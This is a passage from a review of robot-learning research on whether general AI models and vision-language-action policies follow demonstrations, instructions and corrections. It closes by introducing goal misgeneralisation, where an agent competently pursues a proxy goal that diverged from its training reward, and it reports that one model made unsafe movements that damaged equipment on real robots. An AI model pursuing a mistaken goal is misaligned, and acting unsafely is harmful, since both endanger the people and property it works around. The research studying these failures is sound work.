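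GPT-Policy is slow. Each decision in the four tasks above took 12 to 20 seconds, including the movement. One successful run of the towel task with a video used an estimated 5 million tokens, the pieces of text and image that models process and companies charge for. A run without the video used 12 million and completed only 55% of the task. Single runs with two other models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, used fewer tokens but completed only 30% and 20% of it.

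### When a demonstration doesn't help

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on a far larger scale, with 50 runs of each of the 42 tabletop tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot. As in GPT-Policy, Astra chose positions for the grippers and conventional software moved the arms. Astra could make up to 100 decisions per attempt.

Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.5%, the highest score on the benchmark. The best of the 40 policies trained on robot data averaged 19.3%. However, Astra had an advantage because the researchers gave it a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the other policies had not received. Astra succeeded in 31% of attempts at open-ended tasks, such as picking up whichever object the instruction names, but in only 4% of attempts at precision tasks. It built a tower in 2% of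 attempts, compared with 79% for the best trained policy.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether demonstrations helped, using 34 of the tasks and ten arrangements of objects for each. Astra attempted all 340 combinations under three conditions: without a demonstration, with images and gripper positions from a successful attempt, and with a written account of that attempt. The demonstration always came from the same task with the objects arranged differently.

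| Demonstration | Successes out of 340 | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 (22.9%) | | |
| Images and gripper positions | 61 (17.9%) | 31 | 48 |
| Written account | 44 (12.9%) | 18 | 52 |

If the images made no difference, the 79 results that changed should have split about evenly between gains and losses. The gap of 17 is about 1.9 times the standard deviation expected by chance (√79 ≈ 8.9), so the images may have done no harm. But the written account's gap of 34 is about four times the standard deviation, which is hard to explain by chance.

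Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Astra may already have understood the task and lacked only precision, which an example doesn't supply. It may also have copied positions that were right for the demonstrated arrangement but wrong for the new one. The written task descriptions are another likely factor, since they already gave some of the information a demonstration would provide.

These results are hard to reconcile with GPT-Policy's. Cheng and colleagues' choice of tasks that Astra failed without help can't fully explain the difference, because images produced only 2 successes in 150 attempts on the 15 RoboDojo tasks where Astra had no successes in the comparison. Perhaps a demonstration helps when it shows a technique that the model wouldn't otherwise try but can carry out, such as a way to get hold of a flat notebook. Neither study tests this. The RoboDojo result does show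 that giving a capable model an example doesn't always make it better at the task.

Zhang and colleagues also tried real robots, but stopped after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They kept records of 33 attempts, only one of which fully succeeded. These attempts are a selected sample, so they can't give a reliable success rate, but they are a reason to be cautious about the simulated score.

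### Learning from its own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues then interfered with the robot to see whether Astra would notice and adapt. They used eight arrangements of a simple pick-up task, all of which Astra had solved under normal conditions. It still solved all eight when the camera images were upside down, six when they were mirrored, four when the signs of all the coordinates were reversed, and three when every movement had a random error averaging 10 cm.

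In one of the reversed attempts, Astra had to pick up a pair of scissors. After Astra's fourth move, the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table, and Astra wrote that "the forward/back estimate was reversed". The software rejected Astra's next request as unreachable. Astra made more adjustments and lifted the scissors on its 19th decision.

This example, which the researchers selected, looks like learning from experience but has other possible explanations. Reversing the coordinates also changed the permitted ranges in Astra's instructions, which could have given it a clue. Astra might also have been reacting to the latest image without using its record of earlier moves. As Huang and colleagues point out, a policy that responds to what it sees isn't necessarily learning in context. Telling the two apart would require removing the record and checking whether performance drops.

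Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, made this comparison on a real two-armed robot. They ran 12 tasks three times each, with a limit of 100 decisions per attempt. Astra succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts without a record of earlier images, actions and results, and in 19 of 36 with one. The biggest difference was in picking up small objects (cable ties, keys and a hex key), where success rose from 0 of 9 to 8 of 9. A model without a record can repeat a bad grasp because its input doesn't show that it has already tried it.

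This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a general model can improve at a robot task by learning from context. The improvement required no human feedback or demonstration, but it depended on the model. On the same small objects, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 improved from 0 of 9 to 4 of 9, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 1 of 9 to 0 of 9.

Zeng and colleagues' full system, LEXP, adds a planner that divides the task into steps and a module that turns experience into written lessons. Each lesson includes the conditions in which it applies, and the system can reuse it in later attempts. In one series of attempts, a robot moving bread with tongs had trouble seeing their tips. It took 333 seconds to begin a move that would give it a better view, then 88 and 83 seconds in the next two attempts.

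LEXP succeeded in 23 of 36 attempts, compared with 19 for the record alone, a difference that could easily be chance. All of the net gain came from three tasks (moving the bread, sorting items into containers and retrieving something from a drawer), where success rose from 3 of 9 to 7 of 9. On the other nine tasks, both versions succeeded in 16 of 27 attempts. Removing the stored lessons reduced success on those three tasks to 3 of 9, and removing the planner reduced it to 4 of 9. This suggests that both parts help with longer tasks. But if LEXP did well on these three tasks by chance, testing only on them would make its parts look more useful than they are.

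### Rewriting the controller between attempts

Calling a large model before every movement is expensive, and the robot has to wait for each reply. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* avoids this by having a model write a control program that runs the whole attempt by itself. Afterwards, the model receives images and a log from the attempt, along with the program's source code. It identifies the main cause of failure and writes a new program for the next attempt.

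The model, Claude Code, worked on three simulated tasks. It needed three calls to write a program that lifted a cube, and the program then succeeded in four out of four further tests. Putting a drink can in a bin took two calls, and the robot then succeeded 20 times out of 20. The first program searched for a silver can, but the can was red. The second found the average position of everything red, including a marker on the bin, so the arm went the wrong way. The third searched only for the largest red area, and the robot picked up the can.

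Stacking one cube on another was harder. The first seven versions of the program never succeeded, because a sign error put their estimates of the cubes' positions off by 5 to 8 cm. Claude Code eventually found the error, and the twentieth version succeeded 91% of the time. In the remaining failures, the gripper knocked the lower cube while placing the upper one. Claude Code identified this problem but didn't fix it. The paper suggests that releasing the upper cube from slightly higher might work, and a person could have given that advice in a sentence.

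Nobody gave advice or demonstrations during these experiments, so the improvement came from the model's analysis of its own attempts. According to the paper, the method needs no "reward engineering", but the record of each attempt included a reward from the simulator. A physical robot would need some other way to detect success. The choice of model also mattered, since OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, solved none of the three tasks with the same number of revisions.

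A program can also fit the practice task too closely. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program for two simulated hands to play "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" on the piano. After 33 tries in 34 minutes, the program scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalises wrong and missing notes, compared with 0.89 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. But when the researchers moved the tune up two semitones and ran the program unchanged, its score fell to 0.68.

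### Following corrections in plain language

Among these robot studies, only Zeng and colleagues' measures how Astra responds to corrections in words. Astra received written feedback while the robot was transferring barbecue food. When asked to move backwards, it moved the gripper 4.4 cm. A request for more clearance led to a 12.8 cm lift. When asked to get the left arm out of the way, Astra moved it 12 cm and kept the right arm still. It also followed "up, then right" in order, with a 2.7 cm rise and then a 4.2 cm sideways movement.

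GPL needed extensive meta-training to follow sentences like these in simulation, whereas Astra followed them on a real robot without any training by Zeng and colleagues. But these are selected examples from one task, and the researchers don't compare success with and without the feedback. The measurements show that Astra moved as asked, but not whether this made the robot more likely to finish the job. GPL's failure near the green block showed that moving as asked doesn't guarantee success.

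Zeng and colleagues' demonstrations of towel folding illustrate the difference. Given a recording of a smooth, expert fold, Astra grasped the towel's near corners, tried again when the fold failed and eventually gave up. Given a recording that included a recovery from a mistake, it checked that it was holding the edge, pulled the towel closer and inspected the result. The second strategy sounds much better, but the robot may have lacked the dexterity to benefit from it. In the main experiment, which used no such demonstrations, every towel-folding attempt failed, with or without LEXP.

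Chen and colleagues' experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 is still better evidence that a person's words can improve a general model's results, because it measured how often the robot succeeded.

### Is purpose-built meta-training still necessary?

The case for training a robot policy from scratch to understand what people say is now weak. GPL's vocabulary was limited to the fixed sentences in its training. General models contain knowledge of ordinary language, objects and common tasks that no robotics team could reproduce with its own meta-training.

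But general pretraining may not be enough to make a model good at learning from feedback. Klissarov and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its mistakes despite extensive pretraining, and that practice with hints improved it. The robot studies also found large differences between general models. On RoboDojo, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts with the same controls and task descriptions as Astra, and DeepSeek-Flash succeeded in 1.9% of attempts in a smaller test. Some of that gap may come from differences in vision or spatial reasoning, but the results with small objects suggest that models also differ in how well they use a record of their own mistakes.

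Astra's success is also hard to interpret because outsiders can't inspect all of its training. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this limits any claim that Astra has learned a new skill from context. OpenAI may have trained it on many conversations in which it had to respond to corrections or recover from failed actions. In that case, Astra would be an example of successful meta-training by OpenAI, even though the robotics researchers did none.

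A direct test would give one of two copies of a model extra training in learning from feedback, then have people teach both copies the same unfamiliar robot tasks. LMPC's trial was close to this and found a large benefit, but it used a much weaker model than Astra. None of the 2026 robot experiments described here repeats the comparison with a current model, so the size of the benefit for such models is unknown. It could be small if Astra already handles corrections well, or large if Astra sometimes fails to adjust when corrected, as Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

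Training on robot tasks also has advantages unrelated to language. Astra's 4% success rate on precision tasks is well below the 17% of the best overall robot-trained policy, and practice with mathematics hints is unlikely to close that gap. Specialised training is a large one-time expense, while a general model adds delays and token charges to every attempt. Twenty minutes of deliberation may be acceptable for a job that a robot does once, but not for one it does hundreds of times a day. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose that a general model interpret the context and plan, while a faster VLA handles the fine movements.

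## Whether robot models trained on demonstrations follow instructions and corrections

A general model can leave fine movements to a vision-language-action model (VLA) only if the VLA follows instructions. Developers usually judge whether it does by success rates, but a policy can pass many standard tests without using its instruction.

### How a policy can succeed without the instruction

People often collect demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene. If every recording that shows a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a policy can learn to open any cabinet in view, whatever the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, call this a "vision shortcut" and explain it with Bayes' rule. For an image v, an instruction ℓ and an action a,

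π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v).

Here p(a | v) is the probability of the action in that scene, and the fraction is the factor by which the instruction changes it. With one instruction per scene, the numerator and denominator both equal 1, so the instruction changes nothing. Suppose instead that the bowl goes into a drawer in half of a scene's demonstrations and onto a stove in the other half. The drawer instruction then has p(ℓ | v) = 0.5. A movement towards the drawer occurs only with that instruction, so its fraction is 1/0.5 = 2, while the fraction for a movement towards the stove is 0. The policy therefore has to use the instruction to predict the action.

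Lian and colleagues tested how well a policy can perform by relying on the shortcut. They compared an ordinary VLA with one that never received instructions in training or testing, using two collections of simulated tasks, RoboCasa and LIBERO.

| Test | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
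| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The ten tasks in LIBERO Goal share one arrangement of objects. Without an instruction, the policy scored about what it would get by picking one of the ten at random. In the other tests, the scene nearly always identifies the task, so they are poor tests of instruction following, though the ordinary VLA may still have used its instructions. It clearly used them on LIBERO Goal, but code numbers would have identified the ten familiar tasks just as well as sentences.

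Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested policies trained with instructions by changing the instructions and the objects in the scene. In one example, the instruction was to put the salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced it with strings such as "xxx", the robot moved almost exactly as before. When they replaced the bottle of dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty spot. In another example, a policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both.

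These are illustrations, so they don't show how often each failure happens. It's unclear what a policy should do with a meaningless instruction in a scene where it was trained on only one task. But someone who asks for an object that isn't there would probably want the robot to stop.

Lian and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut with a training method called LangForce. It includes a version of the network that prepares an action from the image alone. An extra training term favours prepared actions that make the instruction easier to predict than it would be from the image. On SimplerEnv, a set of four simulated tasks, this raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. The higher success rate alone can't show that the policy became better at following instructions, because testing that requires scenes where the wrong choice is as easy as the right one.

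### Scenes that allow several tasks

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measured how much a scene leaves open. For scenes s and training tasks t, they calculated

H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s).

This *scene entropy* is 0 bits if every scene has one task and 4 bits if every scene has 16 equally common tasks. It is 0.88 bits for the four LIBERO sets together and 3.78 bits for RoboFollow, where four of the six starting set-ups allow 16 tasks each and the other two allow 7 and 4.

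Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on 3,750 simulated demonstrations, then changed the layout, the instruction or both. They scored intent separately from execution, so a policy that reached for the correct object and dropped it still got credit for choosing correctly. These are the intent scores for π0.5, which had the best average:

| Test | Spatial relations | Object properties |
|---|---|---|
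| Familiar layout and instructions | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| The same, with the instruction removed | 16.0% | 16.6% |
| Objects swapped, same instructions | 45.5% | 77.5% |
| Same layout, new combinations of familiar terms | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| Both changed | 44.9% | 34.2% |

Removing the instruction ruined performance even in the familiar layout, so π0.5 had learned to use the words, though partly as labels for particular movements. π0 is a more extreme case, as its score for spatial relations fell from 98.2% to 0.0% when the objects changed places. A policy choosing at random would sometimes have been right, so π0 was probably going to where the objects used to be.

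Poor scene understanding is only part of the problem. Guo and colleagues asked the vision-language part of the fine-tuned π0.5 20 questions about the objects in a scene, and it answered 3 correctly. A newer vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, answered 19 correctly. But when they built a policy on Qwen3-VL and trained it on the object-property tasks, its intent score fell from 67.9% to 6.3% after the objects changed places. Adding LangForce's training method, which had raised success on SimplerEnv, did not help, as the score still fell from 65.1% to 6.3%.

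Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task improved π0.5's scores, but the gap between familiar instructions and new combinations stayed at about 55 percentage points. Training with five wordings per task instead of one raised the score with swapped objects from 72.8% to 79.0%. Guo and colleagues didn't try training on more varied layouts, which would be the most direct way to stop a policy from memorising positions. Their results are therefore better evidence about fine-tuning on a narrow dataset than about the limits of what a VLA can learn. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and 6 of 40 with new ones, but the new instructions also involved different combinations of picking and stacking.

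Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *InstructMove* that π0.5 was much better at choosing an object by name. They fine-tuned it on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, then gave it 100 scenes, each with six kinds of object and a target it hadn't seen before. They repeated every scene with different instructions.

| Instruction | Reached the named object | Reached any object | Lifted any object |
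|---|---|---|---|
| Original target | 74% | | |
| A different object in the scene | 72% | | |
| "Object", with no further description | | 100% | 66% |
| None | | 100% | 64% |
| An object that wasn't there | | 99% | 66% |

A policy that picked one of the six objects at random would reach the target about 17% of the time, so the name did direct the arm. π0.5 also reached 81% of targets from categories absent from the fine-tuning data. But the instruction hardly affected whether the arm grasped something. π0.5 reached for an object even when it had no instruction or a request it couldn't fulfil.

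Spatial relations were again harder. In another test, Zhao and colleagues asked for one of two objects of the same type, such as the one to the left of a third object. The four policies reached the correct one in 36% to 51% of attempts, no better than guessing. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, found the same weakness when they sorted the failures of π0.5 and another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, on 90 LIBERO tasks outside the models' fine-tuning data. About half of the instructions that ever failed did so because the policy misread a spatial reference. For instance, a policy asked for "the middle bowl" took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row.

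These studies suggest that current VLAs can often apply object names to new scenes, probably because their vision-language models learned those names from a huge range of images. Words such as "left" and "middle" depend on the layout, and a policy that has seen few layouts can do well in training by attaching them to fixed positions.

### What more varied training achieved

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, report much better instruction following from a newer model by Physical Intelligence, which also developed π0 and π0.5. The model, π0.7, has about 5 billion weights, and its training data includes demonstrations from many robots and homes, earlier models' attempts, failures, and videos of people.

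The text in each training example also gives the overall task and the current step, such as picking up a peeler, and labels the recording's speed and quality and any mistakes. Some examples include *subgoal images*, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later or at the end of the step. During training, the developers randomly leave out parts of this information so that the policy can work with whatever is available.

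Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data. In each of the 14 tests, the robot received three to six instructions, such as to move an item or wipe up a spill, in a room where it could have done many other things. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did. It also did better with indirect descriptions, such as the object someone would use to eat soup.

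The best evidence against the vision shortcut comes from two tasks that reversed the habits in the data. In the recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked for the opposite, and π0.7 did this far better than the earlier models. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when the data contained only the reverse. This worked well only with subgoal images, such as a picture of the food in the fridge, which leave less room for habit than a sentence does. A separate model generated these images from the instruction and the current view, so some of the interpreting happened outside the policy.

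More varied training data seems to help. Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data substantially reduced success on short unfamiliar tasks, while removing a random 20% did much less harm. This experiment didn't isolate instruction following, but it fits a result from Zhao and colleagues. On a real robot, a version of π0.5 trained on 200 real demonstrations with five objects reached the correct object in 19 of 50 attempts. Training on 200 simulated demonstrations, which covered the same five categories with many different objects, raised this to 26, and training on 2,000 simulated demonstrations plus the 200 real ones raised it to 34.

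π0.7's results don't contradict RoboFollow's. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned older policies on a few layouts, whereas Ai and colleagues tested a broadly trained model with no further training on the tasks. A company that fine-tunes a good VLA for its own workplace could still bring the shortcut back if each workstation in its data has only one task. Physical Intelligence also ran the tests of its own model, and Ai and colleagues say that success falls from over 90% on many familiar tasks to between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones.

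### Repeating a failed attempt with advice

"Put the carrot on the plate" says what to do. "Grasp the carrot by its green end" says how to do it, and many corrections are of this kind. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether VLAs can use such advice. The researchers, at the South Korean university KAIST, ran five public VLAs on four short tasks with a simulated WidowX arm, then repeated every failure under different conditions:

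1. A video model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives a video of the failure and a timeline of the arm's movements from the simulator. It writes a correction of one or two sentences, such as a request to move the gripper further right before closing it.
2. The same model writes a reversed correction that changes right to left, before to after, and so on.
3. The policy tries again from the same starting position with the correction added to its instruction, and separately with the reversed correction.
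4. The policy also makes a plain retry, with the original instruction and a new random seed.

If a policy understands the advice, corrections should recover the most failures and reversed corrections the fewest. This is what happened:

| Policies | Failures | Recovered by plain retry | By correction | By reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
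| Two designed for better instruction following | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

With the general VLAs, 110 failures became successes when the robot tried again without advice, compared with 50 when it received correct advice and 46 when the advice was backwards. Neither of the other two policies, one of which was LangForce, clearly benefited from corrections.

The comparison has an obvious flaw. The random seed fixes the noise that many VLAs use to generate their movements. The plain retry had a new seed, while the corrected attempts kept the one that had already led to failure. Park and colleagues checked this by repeating the corrected attempts with the retry's seed. They also tried adding a neutral sentence that merely told the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. For all five policies and 684 failures together, the recovery rates were:

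| Added to the instruction | Original seed | New seed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 20.9% |
| Neutral sentence | 19.7% | |
| Correction | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| Reversed correction | 8.2% | 10.5% |

A new seed made almost no difference to the corrections. With the same seed as the plain retry, they recovered about 74 failures, only half as many as the retry and close to the 72 or so recovered by the reversed corrections. The extra length doesn't explain the gap either, because the neutral sentence did about as well as a retry. It seems that any small change gives the policy another chance to succeed by luck, and that words about how to move reduce that chance.

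Each correction described a problem at a particular moment, but the policy received it before starting. This timing may also have made the corrections less useful, but they did no better in the nearly half of failures where the problem began at the very first step. The advice was usually sound. Park and colleagues checked 50 corrections by hand and judged that 44 had identified the cause of the failure.

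They also tested giving advice during an attempt. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, watched the robot and could add a sentence every eight steps. When it commented only on failures, average success for the three general VLAs changed from 69.4% to 68.2%. When it described the next movement at every opportunity, success fell to 56.5%. Some of its advice may have been wrong, so this is weaker evidence about the VLAs than the repeated failures. The result is still discouraging for designs in which a general model supervises a VLA through free-form sentences.

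### Training on an instruction for every segment

Park and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. In most robot datasets, each recording has a single instruction. The text stays "put the carrot on the plate" while the arm moves down, closes its gripper, rises and moves sideways, so nothing in the data connects "down" or "right" to a particular movement. This problem is different from the vision shortcut, because a policy could learn to choose the correct task in any scene without learning what "further right" means.

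Park and colleagues measured how much weight the policies' internal attention gave to each part of the text. In LangForce, the correction didn't help even though its words received slightly more attention than those of the task, so the failure wasn't simply due to a lack of attention to the correction.

To test their explanation, the researchers kept the same demonstrations and changed the text. They divided 43,771 recordings into segments and had GPT-5.4 mini write a sentence for each segment, based on existing labels for the arm's movements, for a total of 272,662 sentences. One sentence is an instruction to lower the gripper over a spoon and close it. They trained one version of each of the five VLAs with these sentences and a control version with only the original instructions.

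The simplest test of the result is whether the arm moves in the instructed direction. For each failure, Park and colleagues compared the path after "move right" with the path after "move left". If the first path lay further to the right, they counted the policy as following the direction. A policy unaffected by the words would score about 50%.

| | Original instructions | With a sentence for each segment |
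|---|---|---|
| Followed the stated direction | 52.7% | 84.4% |
| Typical movement in that direction | 0.15 cm | 1.74 cm |
| Failures recovered by plain retry | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Failures recovered by correction | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| Failures recovered by reversed correction | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Success without advice | 50.9% | 52.8% |
| Success with constant advice | 37.8% | 50.8% |

Before this training, the public versions of the models scored 53.5% on direction. This score doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, because even a mistaken "move left" should have sent the arm left. The increase to 84.4% is good evidence for the researchers' explanation, since the movements in the training data were the same for both versions.

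But following the direction didn't make the robot much better at its tasks. Corrections recovered more failures after the new training, though still fewer than plain retries. Reversed corrections also recovered more, which would be surprising if the policies had only learned to follow directions. A neutral sentence recovered 11.8% of failures, almost the same as a correction, so much of the gain may have come from extra text no longer disrupting the policies. Only one of the five policies, InternVLA-M1, recovered more failures with corrections than with retries (21.0% to 16.5%), and that difference could be due to chance.

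Park and colleagues point out that success is an indirect measure of whether policies follow instructions and corrections, since policies can often do these tasks from the scene alone and retries fix many failures. The corrections may also have lacked necessary information. "Further right" gives no distance, and a gripper that moves 2 cm when it needed to move 1 cm still misses.

The researchers therefore designed three tasks in which only the instruction contained the information the policy needed. The policy had to approach a carrot around an invisible barrier, grasp a stated end of the carrot, or put a spoon on a stated half of a towel. None of the policies followed the path instruction, and every success in that task came from passing over the barrier. In the other two tasks, between 35% and 55% of each group's successes used the correct end or half, compared with the 50% expected from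 guessing. The new training didn't help, probably because the sentences in its data mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned sides or parts of objects.

The experiments were all in simulation, with one type of arm and short tasks. Unlike the old instructions, the new sentences changed during the recording and described movements, and Park and colleagues can't tell which of these two differences caused the result. They didn't test π0.5 or π0.7.

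### Where corrections do help

Corrections work better when the system can reliably turn them into movement. Developers can train the policy on such commands or have another program convert them into something the robot will carry out.

Kwon and colleagues chose conversion. Their system, CorrectVLA, doesn't give the correction to the VLA at all. A person watches a failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini extracts the direction, the rough size and the time window, and the system adds the result to the VLA's own action:

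corrected action = aₜ + w φ(t).

The weight w sets the size and direction of the change. "More" corresponds to between 0.5 and 0.8 of the largest step the controller allows. The function φ(t) rises from 0 at the start of the window to 1, then returns to 0 at the end. Afterwards the VLA continues on its own, ideally from a position where it can act correctly. This calculation makes the arm move down more, so the method works even with a policy that can't interpret the word "down".

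A small push can fix only some errors. Kwon and colleagues found that in 22% to 23% of the instructions the VLA failed to carry out, it went to the right place but moved too far, too little or with the wrong force. In the rest, it chose the wrong object or abandoned the task partway through, which a small push can't fix.

In simulation, the method recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare this with plain retries, and given Park's results, some of these attempts would likely have succeeded anyway. Their test on a real xArm7 is more convincing. They moved the robot's base, which made π0.5 repeatedly miss its grasps. Without corrections, it picked and placed familiar objects in 10 of 30 trials in each of two tests, and a new object in 2 of 30. With corrections, it succeeded in 30, 30 and 24 of 30. The robot succeeded too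 rarely without corrections for luck to explain the improvement. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials, with or without a correction.

The real robot made nearly the same mistake each time, so one sentence could serve for ten trials. When mistakes vary, a stored correction can do harm. Let p be the failure rate without the correction, ρ the share of failures that it fixes and β the share of successes that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

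pρ − (1 − p)β.

In one simulated task, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. The VLA failed in 9 of 50 attempts. Applying the correction every time fixed 5 of those failures but turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures, so the success rate fell by 6 percentage points. The correction was useful only when applied as a second try after a failure.

The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, and people unfamiliar with the robot might judge distances and times less well. GPT-5 mini, given the same videos, recovered no failures in up to ten tries, but it's a small model and they gave it only a simple prompt. They also didn't test whether a form with boxes for direction, size and time would work as well as a sentence.

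Two systems from 2024, *Yell At Your Robot* and *RT-H*, use robot policies trained on short commands, including corrections such as "move arm left". In such designs, as Park and colleagues describe them, a higher-level model chooses the command and a lower-level policy carries it out. The policy can follow these commands because it learned what they mean, but it isn't suited to free-form advice outside that set, a limitation similar to GPL's.

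π0.7 extends this approach to a much larger set of commands. Because people labelled its training data step by step, a person can coach it through an unfamiliar task one step at a time. Ai and colleagues did this with air-fryer and toaster tasks that were missing from the robot data, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. Simply asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato wouldn't have worked. It did much better with instructions to pick up the potato, open the air fryer and so on, while the earlier models did very poorly even with coaching.

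Ai and colleagues also used the instructions from coached attempts to train a higher-level model that gives π0.7 its next instruction. On five tasks, the robot then did about as well without a coach as with one, and this took no new demonstrations. LMPC also trained on saved teaching sessions, but a coach for π0.7 mostly says what to do next. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction like "open the fridge door" doesn't explain how to grip the handle, and they use subgoal images to supply some of that detail. Their results therefore don't answer Park's question about advice on how to move.

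π0.7 does respond to one kind of *how*, its labels for speed, quality and mistakes. At run time, the developers always request the highest quality and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding experiment, models trained with the labels kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, while models trained without them could get worse. These labels appeared beside the matching movements throughout training, which is what ordinary instructions lack for words like "further right".

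In Chen and colleagues' *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, a language model converts corrections into program code, and the system needed fewer corrections once it had saved earlier ones. If someone says to release an object lower, the language model can change the height in the code, which the arm then follows exactly. It can also interpret advice about which object to use, which part to hold or what to do first. CorrectVLA's small push can't express any of these. However, the program can only use skills the robot already has. Folding a shirt needs continuous adjustments to soft cloth, which are hard to write as code and which VLAs learn from demonstrations.

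## Unfamiliar tasks, faulty corrections and knowing when to ask

If a robot can't do what a user asks, it should stop or ask for help. A meta-trained policy may instead carry out a familiar task that resembles the request, and further corrections can make it more confident in the wrong task. A mathematical account of meta-learning explains both failures.

### Weighing the training tasks

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, analysed networks with a memory, such as RL². They showed that a network which fully minimises its meta-training loss acts as if it were using Bayes' rule to work out which training task it is facing. For a policy that copies experts, as GPL does, the same reasoning gives

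π(a | s, words, attempts) = Σ_T P(T | s, words, attempts) π*_T(a | s).

Here π*_T is the expert for training task T, and P(T | …) is the probability that T is the current task, given the policy's input. The policy mixes the experts' actions and gives more weight to experts whose tasks fit the words and the earlier attempts.

Training pushes the network toward this calculation without anyone programming it in. As in GPL's choice between two doors, the loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often the experts take each action in that situation. Those frequencies reflect how common each task is and how well it fits the evidence.

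In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) checked the theory on 14 small problems with known optimal solutions. Ten involved predicting the next item in a random sequence, and four involved choosing between two slot machines. After meta-training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal Bayesian solutions. Their internal states also closely matched the running tallies a Bayesian would keep, though they sometimes stored unnecessary details, such as the order of coin tosses.

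### A task with no prior weight

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability for each task, its *prior*. For a meta-trained policy, this is the task's share of the training distribution. Ortega and colleagues assume that the true task is among those the system considers, but a user may request a task that isn't.

Suppose a robot arm can lift blocks, but it was trained only to place a red block on the table in front of, beside or behind a green one. A user wants the red block on top of the green one. The robot first puts it in front, and the user says "Move up". In training, "up" always meant towards the far edge of the table, so the robot next puts the red block behind the green one, leaving a small gap. The user says "Closer to the green block".

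The table gives invented probabilities of a user making each remark, depending on which position they want. Multiplying each belief by the probability of the remark, then rescaling the column to add up to 100%, gives the updated beliefs.

| Position of red block | Prior | Probability of "Move up" | Belief after it | Probability of "Closer to the green block" | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
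| In front | 50% | 0.1 | 19% | 0.1 | 5% |
| Beside | 30% | 0.3 | 35% | 0.3 | 29% |
| Behind | 20% | 0.6 | 46% | 0.5 | 65% |
| On top | 0% | 0.9 | 0% | 0.8 | 0% |

"On top" explains the two remarks best, with a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for "behind". But "on top" started with a probability of zero, and multiplying can't raise it, so the corrections only shift probability among the wrong positions. The robot ends up 65% sure of one of them, more confident than it was at the start. If stacking had made up 1% of the training tasks, its probability would have risen to 3% after the first correction and 7% after the second, and more corrections of this kind would eventually have made it the most probable.

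Real networks don't follow this calculation exactly. Mikulik and colleagues point out that their result holds only if the network can represent the optimal solution and training finds it, and neither is certain for a complex robot task. Networks can also reuse parts of tasks they have learned, as GPL did when it handled familiar colours and shapes in new combinations. A policy that has learned "on top of" with cups and plates might manage it with blocks, even if it never trained on that exact task.

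The theory doesn't predict when this will work. Training determines the best response only for inputs that can occur in training, and what a network does with other inputs depends on its design and on which patterns were easiest for it to learn. Ortega and colleagues say they know of no adequate formal language for describing how the structure of the training tasks affects such generalisation. They also warn that minimising the average loss produces strategies that ignore risk, so there is no particular reason to expect a policy to be cautious when its assumptions are wrong.

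### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

Sometimes a policy's skills carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent still acts capably in a changed environment, but it scores badly because it appears to pursue a reward R′ that differs from the training reward R. R′ must have correlated with R during training and stopped correlating with it afterwards.

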